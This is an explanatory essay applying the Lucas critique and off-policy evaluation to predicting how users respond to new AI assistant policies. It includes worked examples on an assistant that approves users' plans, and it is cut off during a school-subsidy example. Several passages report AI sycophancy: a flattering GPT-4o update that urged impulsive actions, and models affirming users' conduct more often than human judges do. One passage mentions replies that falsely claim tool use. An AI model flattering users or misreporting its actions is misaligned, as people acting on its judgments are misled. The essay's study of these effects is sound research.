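# Can behaviour models fitted under old policies predict human responses to new AI policies?

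## Policies, logs and models of user behaviour

A model of user behaviour is a statistical description of how people respond to what an AI system shows or tells them. Companies that run chatbots or recommender systems (the software that picks videos, songs or products for each visitor) fit such models to records of a system already in use, then use the models to predict how people will respond to a version that hasn't been released. They may predict commercial outcomes, such as how many people will play a song, or safety outcomes, such as how many will act on bad advice.

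What people know about the system partly determines whether the prediction comes true. They learn what it tends to do, and they may treat the same recommendation differently when a different system makes it. Robert Lucas raised a similar problem in economics in 1976. He argued that people change their behaviour when a government changes its rules, so patterns in past data can stop holding under a new public policy. With AI, the rule that changes is the system's own, and "policy" is the technical term for that rule.

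### Basic terms

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses what to show or say. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses the example of a streaming service's home page, with one prominent slot for a playlist, a podcast or an audiobook. Each time someone opens the page, the system receives a context, meaning the user and circumstances such as the time of day, and picks an item. The policy is the probability of each pick in each context, written $\pi(a \mid x)$ for action $a$ in context $x$. Under some policies, the system always picks the same item in a given context, while under others the pick is partly random. The old policy is the one that was running when the company recorded its data, and the new policy is the one whose effects someone wants to predict.

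Logged data are the records of what the system showed or said and what each user did next. For the home page, one record consists of the context, the item and whether the user streamed it. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020), which deals with logs from a fashion recommender, treats the probability of a record as a product of three factors:

$$p(x)\;\cdot\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\;\cdot\;P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, a)$$

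The first factor is how often context $x$ comes up, the second is the policy, and the third is the probability that a user who sees item $a$ in context $x$ gives response $y$, such as a click. The developer sets only the policy. *Double Clipping* (2023) points out that the log holds no response to anything the old policy did not pick. For example, if a user saw a podcast at eight o'clock, nobody knows what that user would have done with a playlist instead.

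A chatbot fits the same scheme less neatly. The context is the conversation up to the user's latest message, the action is the reply, and the response is whatever the user does next, which may be another message, a thumbs-up, or something offscreen that isn't logged. The policy is the language model plus its standing instructions and settings, so it can change without a new model, and "the old policy" can be several policies under one product name. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that the rate of undesired replies often varied more within the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and the next, and they name changes to the standing instructions as a complication.

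A user model is a statistical or simulated description of how users respond, fitted to data. It estimates the third factor. The simplest kind is a table showing how often each type of user streamed each item when it was shown to them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural network to predict what a user will choose from the next list of items, given the lists the user has already seen and the choices they made. Chatbot users respond in text, so a model of them can be a language model. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained one on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to write the user's next message.

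An influence estimate is a prediction, made before release, of how a system will change what users do, believe or want. Carroll and colleagues use their network to produce one by simulation. They start from a user's recorded history, let the new recommender pick a list, sample a choice from the network, add both to the history, and repeat. This produces a simulated path of the user's preferences under a recommender the user has never used. The network must therefore make predictions from histories unlike any in its training data. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and hope that logs collected under many different policies will reduce it.

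Some predictions made before release cover only the system's behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues that used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted undesired replies, such as false statements about having used a tool. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15, or as a little under 7. The study doesn't predict how users will react, because their messages are old and the simulation stops before anyone could respond to the new reply. Estimating influence requires both this kind of forecast and a user model that predicts what people will do about the reply.

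### Forecasting next week and predicting a change

In *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, Athey (2019) describes the standard machine-learning task as using a set of examples with known inputs and outcomes to predict the outcomes for a new set of inputs. The analyst assumes that the observations are independent and that inputs and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both sets, meaning that the same combinations occur at the same rates. A streaming company is close to that situation if it keeps its policy unchanged and wants to predict how many people will play podcasts next Tuesday. The users, the picks and the habits will be much as they were last Tuesday, so the model can forecast well without correctly capturing why people play podcasts.

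Suppose the old policy shows a news podcast almost only to commuters at seven in the morning, and 40% of them play it. A model whose only input is whether the podcast was in the slot will forecast next week's plays very well under that policy. The company then considers showing the podcast to everyone, all day. The 40% describes commuters at seven, and the model contains no information about anyone else. Its past accuracy doesn't reveal this gap, because it was measured only in weeks when the same policy determined the audience.

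The usual safeguard is to keep some data back from training and check the model against them. Athey notes that this works for prediction, where the held-back data contain the right answers, but that an analyst who wants the effect of a change usually has no such answers. Naous and colleagues used a strict version of this check. They put all of a person's conversations on one side of the split, so they tested the model only on people whose messages were not in the training data. But those people had been talking to the same generation of ChatGPT as everyone in the training data, so the test measures how well the model carries over to new people, not to a new assistant.

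### The frozen prediction

The most direct way from an old log to a new policy is to replace the middle factor and leave the other two as they were. The result is a frozen prediction:

$$P_{\text{frozen}}(y) \;=\; \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)\; P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, a)$$

Here $x$ includes the user's history. The analyst takes the old probability of each response, given that history and what the system shows, weights it by how often the new policy would show that thing, and averages over all contexts. (Importance weighting, a technique that counts some logged records more heavily than others, aims at the same average without a user model.)

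*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A user makes a vague request and the system recommends one of two items. Users buy the first 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time. The old policy recommends each equally often, so half of all users buy something (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5). A new policy always recommends the second item, so the frozen prediction, made without running the new policy, is that 80% of users will buy.

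The number is right only if an equality holds:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x, a) \;=\; P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, a)$$

for every context and action that can arise under the new policy. A developer can try to estimate the right-hand side from the log. The left-hand side has no data behind it until people meet the new system. The equality is a claim of invariance, the property of staying the same when the policy changes, and such a claim means little until somebody says which changes it covers. Listeners' responses might survive a reshuffle of the home page and not survive a switch to songs that a machine composed.

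The formula also reuses the old $p(x)$, the mix of users and requests. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of this in their setting by having GPT-5.4 reply both to conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2 and to conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.4. The shift in requests mattered less than technical flaws in the replay. They calculate that without those flaws, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They do not expect this to hold after a sudden jump in what a model can do. The figure also covers only the model's replies, so it does not test the equality between old and new user responses.

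In a conversation each response becomes part of the next context. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore write the probability of a whole exchange as a product over turns:

$$\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t, y_t)\; P(y_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything said before turn $t$, $y_t$ is the user's message in that turn and $a_t$ is the reply to it. To predict for a new assistant, the analyst puts in the new $\pi$ and keeps $P$. Users may well end up saying quite different things, since new replies lead the conversation to new places. The frozen part is the rule that leads from a given history to the next message, and Tennenholtz and colleagues assume outright that this rule depends on the history alone.

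### An assistant that judges plans

Suppose users describe a plan to an assistant, such as leaving a job or buying a used car, and the assistant either approves or objects. Half of all plans are good. The old assistant approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, or 60% of all plans. The new one approves every good plan and 80% of bad ones, or 90% of all plans. In the logs, users act on the plan after an approval and never after an objection.

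In the user model, the probability of acting is 1 after an approval and 0 after an objection. If we apply this model unchanged to the new assistant, the predicted rate of action equals the rate of approval, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The predicted share of plans that are both bad and acted on is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 under the old assistant.

| Share of all users | Old assistant (logged) | New assistant (frozen prediction) |
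|---|---|---|
| Receive an approval | 60% | 90% |
| Act on a good plan | 45% | 50% |
| Act on a bad plan | 15% | 40% |
| Act at all | 60% | 90% |

Of the 30-point rise in action, 25 points are people acting on bad plans.

The numbers are invented, but AI assistants do tend to approve of what users do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared AI models with human judges on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of the cases where the humans did not. A policy can also become more approving quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

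The users in the example are less realistic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions with or without advice from a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured what the person was already inclined to do. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised the 29 points to 59 and brought people together less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users discount the amount of flattery they are used to and react to anything beyond it. If so, the effect of an approval depends on how readily the assistant usually approves, which the two-entry user model cannot represent.

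### Six assumptions

A developer who relies on a frozen prediction makes six assumptions, and ordinary life supplies a violation of each.

- *Exogeneity*: a user's response depends on what the system shows and not on the policy that chose it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, give the example of a Facebook user who skips an interesting post for fear that a click will fill the feed with similar ones.
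- *Overlap*: whatever the new policy may do, the old one also did, at least sometimes, in the same situation. If a homework assistant has never refused to write an essay, its log contains no student's reaction to a refusal.
- *Complete record*: the log contains everything that affected both the system's choice and the user's response. An editor who pushes a band's playlist because the band is in town breaks this if the log omits the concert, which would have raised listening anyway.
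- *Stable dynamics*: users' habits, beliefs and preferences change by the same process under both policies. In a varied feed each cooking video may make a viewer a little keener on cooking, and in a feed of nothing else each further one may make the same viewer sick of it.
- *No spillovers*: one user's response does not depend on what other users saw. A side street that a navigation app recommends to one driver is a good short cut, until the app recommends it to every driver and they stop following the advice.
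- *Stable measurement*: a recorded signal means the same under both policies. A thumbs-up that mostly marked a correct answer from a blunt assistant may mostly mark a pleasant one from a flattering assistant.

The developer can partly control overlap and the completeness of the record. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that a policy that explores, for example by sometimes picking at random, meets the overlap condition. Douglas and colleagues add that when the system picks at random, with probabilities that depend only on the logged context, no hidden cause can affect both the pick and the response. In the plan example, overlap already holds because the old assistant approved some bad plans and objected to others, and approved most good ones. A larger log from the old policy cannot confirm exogeneity, stable dynamics, the absence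 of spillovers or stable measurement, because these all concern people living with the new policy.

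## The Lucas critique and why responses change with the rule

In the early 1970s, economists advised governments using large systems of equations, fitted to past data, that described how households spend, how firms invest and how wages move. They compared public policies by running each one through the equations. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that these comparisons were useless for judging the consequences of a government's choice, however well the equations forecast, because people's behaviour would change with the public policy. He was criticising the assumption of exogeneity, which the frozen prediction also depends on.

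### The argument, premise by premise

Lucas wrote the economists' method roughly as follows:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t,\, g_t,\, \theta,\, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the economy, $g_t$ is what the government does (a tax rate, say), and $\varepsilon_t$ is chance. Economists estimated the numbers in $\theta$, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend, from past data and kept them fixed while varying $g_t$.

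The first premise of Lucas's argument is that people follow decision rules, which $\theta$ summarises. A household, for example, has some way of deciding how much of a pay rise to spend. The second premise is that a good decision rule depends on what people expect. A household that expects the rise to last will spend more of it than one that expects to lose it next year. The third is that expectations depend on how the government behaves, since people who have lived under a rule for setting taxes have some idea of what comes next. So when the government changes its rule, $\theta$ changes too. If $\lambda$ stands for the government's rule, the economist needs to know the function $\theta(\lambda)$, but the old data show its value only for the old rule.

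People's responses can change with the policy rule even if they don't foresee the government's every move. Kydland and Prescott note in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that partial predictability is enough, as when people expect lower tax rates in recessions.

Lucas also explained why the equations could forecast well and still mislead. Forecasters kept refitting them, and shifted the constants when recent errors all ran in one direction. This kept next quarter's forecast close to the truth while $\theta$ drifted, but it gave no information about a rule nobody had tried. Similarly, a developer who refits a user model every week can predict next week's behaviour well without learning how users would respond to an untried policy.

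### A tax credit for machines

Lucas's most concrete case is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price when a firm buys equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much such credits raise investment, treating every tax change as permanent. But governments often use the credit to fight recessions, and then they intend it to be temporary, so that firms buy now instead of later.

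A $100 machine with a 10% credit illustrates Lucas's formula. He used a capital cost of 14% a year and assumed that machines lose 15% of their value a year. Using the machine for one year costs the firm what it paid, plus 14% of that amount, minus what the machine is worth at the end of the year.

| Situation | Firm pays | Worth after a year | Cost of one year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, none expected | $100 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
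| Credit in force for good | $90 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| No credit now, 20% chance of one next year | $100 | $83.30 | $30.70 |
| Credit now, none next year | $90 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by only $2.90, because next year's buyers can also get new machines at a discount, which lowers the value of used ones. The last two rows describe a government that offers the credit for one year at a time, with gaps of five years on average. When it switches the credit on, the cost falls by $13.10. In Lucas's model, the number of machines that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one. He expected a somewhat smaller ratio if firms take longer than a year to adjust.

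A firm sees the same 10% discount under a permanent credit and a temporary one, but it responds differently because a different rule produced the discount. An economist who fitted a model under permanent credits would badly underestimate the response to a temporary one.

Lucas credited the idea to Frank Knight, Milton Friedman and John Muth, and wrote that the founders of econometrics, including Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, had anticipated most of his criticisms. In 1953 Marschak gave the example of a monopolist who pays a tax. While the tax stays the same, the firm can choose its output from past records of output and profit, but once the tax changes it needs to understand demand and costs separately. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea back further, to Ragnar Frisch's notion of autonomy, the degree to which a relationship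 survives when other parts of the system change. Trygve Haavelmo illustrated autonomy in 1944 with a car. A driver can measure precisely how speed depends on pressure on the throttle and use the result every day, but that relationship may fail if someone alters the engine.

### What an approval is worth

Lucas's account of the Phillips curve, the historical pattern in which high inflation went with low unemployment, is closer to the situation of someone using an AI assistant. In his model a seller sees the price of their own product go up and cannot tell whether customers want more of it or whether all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to produce more. The seller's best response to an unexpected price rise is proportional to

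$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of individual prices around the general level and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general level itself. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If erratic public policy triples $\sigma^2$, it falls to one quarter, and the seller responds half as much to the same price rise. Steady inflation, which sellers come to expect, does not raise output at all.

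An approval from the assistant that judges plans is also a signal whose meaning depends on the rule behind it. Half of all plans are good, and the old assistant approved 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an approved plan was good:

$$P_{\text{old}}(\text{good} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 75\%$$

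The new assistant approves every good plan and 80% of bad ones, so the same calculation gives 0.50 / 0.90, or 56%.

Suppose a user gains 2 by acting on a good plan, loses 3 by acting on a bad one, and neither gains nor loses by not acting. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance that the plan is good is above 60%. Under the old assistant, users with these stakes act after an approval and do nothing after an objection, when the chance that the plan is good is 12.5%. This is exactly the behaviour in the logs. Under the new assistant, a user who knows how freely it approves will not act after an approval either.

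| | Old assistant | New assistant, uninformed users | New assistant, informed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance users give an approved plan of being good | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| True chance | 75% | 56% | 56% |
| Share of users who act | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| Average gain per user | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0 |

The frozen prediction that 90% will act is right for uninformed users, but no informed users act, even though both groups read the same words on the screen. In a mixed population, the share who act is therefore 90% times the uninformed share. If more than a third of users are informed, fewer people act under the new assistant than under the old one, whereas the frozen prediction was a rise of 30 points.

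### A possible shift of unknown size

The 60% threshold came from stakes assumed in the example. The developer could not have found it in the log, because anyone with a threshold between 12.5% and 75% would have acted after every approval from the old assistant and never after an objection. An informed user with a threshold of 50% would still act on an approval, so the frozen prediction holds for that user. If thresholds were spread evenly between 12.5% and 75%, about 69% of informed users would still act on an approval, and 62% would act overall. The same log and the same change of assistant are therefore compatible with 0%, 62% or 90% of informed users acting, depending on their thresholds.

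A bigger change in the assistant also does not always mean a bigger change in behaviour. Suppose the new assistant approves every good plan and a share $b$ of the bad ones. The chance that an approved plan is good is then $1/(1+b)$, which stays above 60% as long as $b$ is below two thirds. The developer could raise the approval rate for bad plans from 30% to 65% without changing what informed users with the 60% threshold do after an approval, but at 67% all of them would stop acting.

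Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". That is too strong, because in this example the best response stays the same over a wide range of policies. The argument proves that a relationship can fit the old data perfectly and still fail under a new rule, and that accuracy under the old rule is no evidence that the relationship will hold under the new one. It doesn't establish the size or direction of the failure, since the fitted relationship understated the response to the tax credit and overstates the response to the approving assistant.

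### People who do not optimise, or do not notice

Lucas assumed that people use the best decision rule available to them, but his argument also applies to people who use cruder rules. A user who has never heard of Bayes' rule might stop following the assistant after two approved plans in a row turn out badly. The chance that any given pair of approved plans both turn out badly is about 6% under the old assistant (0.25 × 0.25) and 20% under the new one (0.44 × 0.44). This user's behaviour will therefore shift too, though later and less predictably than that of someone using the best rule. The frozen prediction still holds for people who would act on any approval out of habit, whatever happened the last time.

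Marcellino and Salmon (2001) raise a more basic objection in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*. They argue that fully rational people would have known that governments change policy and would have chosen a decision rule that allowed for it, so they have no reason to choose a new rule when the change comes. This is a fair criticism of how Lucas described the change, but it does little to help someone predict responses from an old log. A user's complete rule might be "act on approvals while the assistant seems selective, and ignore them once it seems to approve everything". That rule stays the same under a new policy, but if the old assistant was selective throughout, a model fitted to its log captures only the first half of the rule.

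Marcellino and Salmon make a stronger point about robust rules, which people choose because they work tolerably well in many circumstances, even if they are ideal in none. Someone who asks a knowledgeable friend before any expensive decision, whatever the assistant says, may behave the same way under both assistants. They also note that one person among millions may react to each government action without trying to work out the government's rule. These are theoretical possibilities, and how many people fit them has to be measured.

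Users may also fail to notice that the assistant has changed. Suppose a user knows how both assistants behave and starts out 98% sure of still having the old one. The old assistant approves 60% of plans and objects to 40%, while the new one approves 90% and objects to 10%, so each approval is evidence for the new assistant and each objection is evidence for the old. With the 60% threshold, the user stops acting on approvals once the probability of having the new assistant passes 69%. If the new assistant is in fact running and the user learns only from its verdicts, that takes about 21 plans on average, or almost two years for somebody who asks about one plan a month. A trial lasting a few weeks would therefore seem to confirm the frozen prediction.

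Real users can learn faster, for instance from the news or from a plan that goes badly wrong, or more slowly, because nobody tells them the two approval rates. Lucas accepted that people may not understand a change in advance, and thought that outsiders then have little hope of predicting the response. He did not think this justified relying on the old equations, which may also be inaccurate while people are confused. He wrote that governments that want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

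### Changes too small to notice

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when a central bank can safely ignore the critique. They split the effect of an action into two parts. The direct effect is what happens if people keep believing the bank follows its usual rule, which corresponds to the frozen prediction. The "expectations-formation effect" is what happens because people change their beliefs about the rule.

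They simulated an economy in which the central bank follows one of two rules. Money growth averages about 3% a year under one and about 13% under the other. People see how fast money grows but not which rule is in force, and they start out 98% sure that it is the slower one. In one simulation, the bank gives money growth a small push every month for four years, each two thirds of the standard deviation of its usual monthly shocks. In another, it applies the same total over four months, with monthly pushes of eight standard deviations, and then stops.

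The small, steady pushes did more to change people's minds. After four years people put the probability of the slow rule at only 4%, and this change in beliefs lowered output by 3.5 standard deviations (measured by the normal variation of the direct effect), about as much as the direct effect had raised it. The four enormous pushes quickly convinced people that the rule had changed, but they returned to their old view when the pushes stopped, and after four years the effect on output through beliefs was only 0.17 standard deviations. The distance between the rules also mattered. When Leeper and Zha set the two growth rates to 6.4% and 9.4%, closer to American experience, the steady pushes had almost no effect through beliefs.

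They derived a practical check from this. The analyst divides the direct effect of a planned action by the normal variation of such effects. If the result is close to 2 or above it, people may well notice that something has changed, and the prediction becomes suspect. If it is well below 2, the action is "modest". A large value is only a warning, since several of the simulated actions scored above 2 and hardly changed beliefs.

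Leeper and Zha then applied the check to decisions that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, faced in 1990. Holding its interest rate at 8.2% for four years scored about 7 for both output and unemployment, far too high to count as modest. Raising the rate to about 9% over four months scored at most 1.5, which did count as modest, but the predicted effect was still large. In their model, the chance of a recession in 1991 was 53% with the increase and 27% under the path the bank actually took. These comparisons come from the model and can't be checked against outcomes, because the bank never tried the alternatives.

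The same check works for the assistant. Out of ten plans, the old assistant approves six on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and the new one approves nine. The difference is just under two standard deviations, so a user who has brought ten plans has seen nothing very unusual. After forty plans, the gap is nearly four standard deviations. The same release can therefore be a modest change for occasional users but not for heavy ones. If users learn as the people in these simulations do, a slight but permanent lean towards approval will change their behaviour more in the long run than a few days of extravagant flattery.

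### Looking for the breaks

The events of the 1970s seemed to support Lucas's critique. The Phillips curve had linked high inflation with low unemployment, but American inflation reached 12% in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9% the following month. Goutsmedt and colleagues recount that the economists whose models Lucas had attacked, including Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder, doubted that changed expectations were the explanation. They argued that the importance of the critique should be tested.

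For a long time few people tested the Lucas critique. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded what evidence each one offered. They found "virtually no evidence" in support of the critique. They also tested it on the demand for money in the United Kingdom, using tests of super exogeneity, which check whether a relationship stays the same when the process that drives its inputs changes. Their results went against the critique. They reported that many other studies had found the same for other relationships.

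A relationship can pass a test like this for reasons that have little to do with the next change of rule. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) points out that past changes in the rule may have been small, or that behaviour may depend only weakly on the rule. Rudebusch examined both possibilities in an artificial economy where the critique was true by construction, because people looked ahead and understood the central bank's rule. The rule shifted by as much as researchers think the Federal Reserve's did in recent decades. He drew repeated samples of data from this economy, fitted a standard backward-looking model, which is based only on past values, and tested whether its coefficients had changed. Overall, the model showed "a remarkable resiliency" to the shifts.

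This result suggests that economists could often use simple models safely for changes in monetary rules of the usual size. It also means that when a test on real data finds no break, behaviour may still have shifted by an amount too small to detect.

Other simulations give different estimates of the size of the effect. Rudebusch reports that John Taylor found modest effects in 1989, using an estimated model and a switch between fixed and flexible exchange rates. Jesper Lindé found significant shifts in 2001, using data from a calibrated business-cycle model and central bank rules stated in terms of the money supply. Rudebusch considers Lindé's model less relevant because models of that type reproduce the ups and downs of the real economy poorly. The results also depend on the test. According to *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009), a change in the central bank's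 rule alters the size of a model's random errors as well as its coefficients. Once the analysis allowed for this, the critique mattered in simulated data.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, used real American data from 1966 to 1997. They first looked for a change of rule in October 1979, soon after Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve. They fitted an equation for the Federal Reserve's interest rate to the years before that date, and its typical error rose from 0.77 percentage points in those years to 1.85 afterwards. Only one of their two formal tests found a break at that date, but they treated the break as real because the Federal Reserve had announced new procedures at the time.

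Estrella and Fuhrer then compared two kinds of equation for inflation and output. One kind used only past values, like the models Lucas criticised. The other included people's expectations of the future, as he recommended. The backward-looking equations fitted the data far better, and some of the forward-looking ones appeared to be less stable when the rule changed. A model that describes expectations wrongly can fail after a rule change as easily as one that leaves them out. Estrella and Fuhrer also warned that stability across past changes does not guarantee stability across future ones.

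That warning applies strongly to AI. The macroeconomic record covers a few decades in which central banks changed how sharply they reacted to inflation, while the assistant in the example becomes much less selective in a single release. The record shows that the predicted shifts can be too small to matter, but we cannot use it to predict how users will respond to a change like the assistant's.

### Predictions from several kinds of shock

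In 2023, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a way around the Lucas critique without specifying a full model of people's decisions. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) compares it with an older method. Both methods start from policy shocks, which are moves by a central bank that its usual rule does not explain. Researchers can estimate the effects of such a move by tracking the economy afterward.

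In the older method, the analyst imitates a new rule with a series of surprises. The central bank departs from its usual rule month after month, and each time people expect it to go back to normal. This is reasonable for small changes over short periods, but people would eventually come to expect the departures. When Kitagawa and Martinalli used the method to choose a path for American interest rates from 2006, it required large surprises over several consecutive quarters, which they found hard to believe.

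McKay and Wolf add shocks of another kind: news about what the central bank will do later. An invented example shows how the pieces combine. Under the old rule, a slump will leave output 2% too low this year and 1% too low next year, with interest rates unchanged. Past data show that a surprise one-point cut this year raises this year's output by 1%. They also show that news of a one-point cut next year raises output by 0.5% now and 1% next year. Under the new rule, the bank would cut rates by one point for every 1% of missing output. If $a$ is this year's cut and $b$ is next year's, the rule requires

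$$a = 2 - a - 0.5b, \qquad b = 1 - b$$

The solution is $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.875$, so output this year is 0.875% too low. A prediction based on surprises alone would give a shortfall of 1%, because it leaves out the benefit of people knowing that next year's cut is coming. The better prediction can include this change in expectations because the data already contain people's reactions to news about the future.

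The method works only under demanding conditions. The economy must be close to linear, so that doubling a rate cut doubles its effect and the effects of separate cuts add up. Researchers must be able to identify several distinct kinds of shock in the data, ideally one for each future date that matters. Kitagawa and Martinalli note that with only a few kinds, the central bank's announcement fixes the expected path of rates only at certain dates. Finally, the rule must affect people only through what they expect the bank to do, so people must behave the same under any two rules that lead them to expect the same interest rates.

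The plan example does not meet this last condition. Two assistants can each approve 60% of plans, one by picking out mostly good ones and the other at random. Users can expect the same number of approvals from either, but 75% of the plans approved by the selective assistant are good, compared with 50% for the random one. The response also jumps at a threshold instead of growing in proportion. A developer could still use the underlying idea by recording how users react when told that an assistant has become more or less selective, which would show how responses vary with what users believe about the policy.

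## Structural estimation of responses to untried policies

If people's responses change with the rule, an analyst can try to model the decision behind the response. In the plan example, a user acts when the chance that a plan is good exceeds some threshold. Users' responses to an approval change with the assistant, but their thresholds depend on what they stand to gain and lose, which a new assistant may not change. A developer who knew the thresholds could work out how likely a plan is to be good when the new assistant approves it, then compare that chance with the thresholds to predict whether users will act.

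A threshold of this kind is a structural parameter, a quantity in a model of decisions, such as a preference, that the analyst assumes stays the same when policy changes. In structural estimation, the analyst estimates these quantities from old data and then recalculates what people would decide under the new policy. The approach owes much to the Cowles Commission, an American research group whose members included Marschak and Leonid Hurwicz. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) credits the commission with the ideas economists use to forecast the effects of policies "never previously experienced".

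### Which changes, and which parameters

Hurwicz argued in 1962 that a relationship is structural only relative to a specified class of changes. In the plan example, the user gains 2 by acting on a good plan and loses 3 by acting on a bad one, so acting is worthwhile when $2p > 3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the plan is good. This gives the 60% threshold. An assistant that approves more freely changes $p$ but not the gain or loss, so the threshold stays at 60%. If the new assistant also helps people get out of bad plans, and this cuts the loss from 3 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/3 and the user will act on an approval that leaves the chance at 56%. The 60% threshold is therefore structural with respect to changes in how readily the assistant approves plans, but not with respect to changes in what it does for people afterwards.

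Marschak had pointed out in 1953 that many questions can be answered with only part of the structure. A developer can predict whether this user will act from the ratio of the loss to the gain alone, since stakes of 20 and 30 give the same threshold as stakes of 2 and 3. But the developer needs both amounts to predict how much better or worse off the user will be.

In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, a review of a book that defends structural estimation, Rust warns that there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters. For example, a user who has acted on many approved plans might come to tolerate more risk, and then the threshold itself would depend on the assistant. Hurwicz's formulation makes this objection easier to handle, because a parameter only has to stay the same under the change that the developer is considering, and whether it does is a factual question.

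### What one log leaves open

Even a parameter that is perfectly invariant is useless if the data don't reveal it. Let $F(q)$ be the share of users who would act on a plan with a chance $q$ of being good. The old assistant's log shows what users do at only two values of $q$, 75% after an approval and 12.5% after an objection:

$$F(0.75) = 1, \qquad F(0.125) = 0$$

The prediction for the new assistant requires $F(0.56)$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Records of a million more users would not narrow that range, because those users would all have faced the same two probabilities.

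A log from a second policy, not necessarily the new one, can settle the matter if an approved plan still has a 56% chance of being good under that policy. For example, an assistant could approve 90% of good plans and 72% of bad ones, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.72) is also 56%.

| Assistant | Approves good plans | Approves bad plans | Chance of a good plan after approval | After objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
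| Old | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Second logged policy | 90% | 72% | 56% | 26% |
| New | 100% | 80% | 56% | 0% |

Suppose that under the second policy 40% of users act after an approval. Then $F(0.56)$ is 40%. The new assistant approves 90% of plans and nobody acts after its objections, so the developer should expect 36% of users to act (0.9 × 0.4), compared with 90% in the frozen prediction. The developer can calculate this without knowing anyone's exact threshold.

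Some other policies would have helped less. If an assistant approves 90% of good plans and 50% of bad ones, an approved plan has a 64% chance of being good. Users who ignore these approvals will presumably ignore weaker ones too. But users with thresholds of 50% and 60% both act at 64%, so we can't tell from their responses that only the first will act at 56%.

The calculation also assumes that users know how reliable each assistant's approvals are. The earlier arithmetic suggested that a user who can learn only from the verdicts may need about 21 plans to notice a change. If the developer ran the second policy for a fortnight without telling anyone, users would mostly act as though approvals were still 75% reliable, and the estimate of $F(0.56)$ would be far too high.

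The missing variation can also come from something other than the assistant's policy. Suppose that only 30% of plans to open a restaurant are good, and that users know this. The old assistant approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, as it does with other plans, so a restaurant plan it approves has a 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or 56%, chance of being good. Users' responses to those approvals are then evidence about how they will respond to the new assistant on other kinds of plans. The developer must assume that the stakes are the same for restaurants as for other plans, which is doubtful, since a failed restaurant costs more than a bad used car.

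### A school subsidy before its first payment

Economists have used this kind of substitution to predict the effects of public policies with no precedent in their data. In 1997 the Mexican government introduced PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural mothers if their children attended school. To evaluate the programme, the government selected 506 villages, began payments in 320 randomly chosen ones, and delayed them by almost two years in the other 186. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, predicted the effect on enrolment using data from only the 186 control villages, then compared their prediction with the experimental result.

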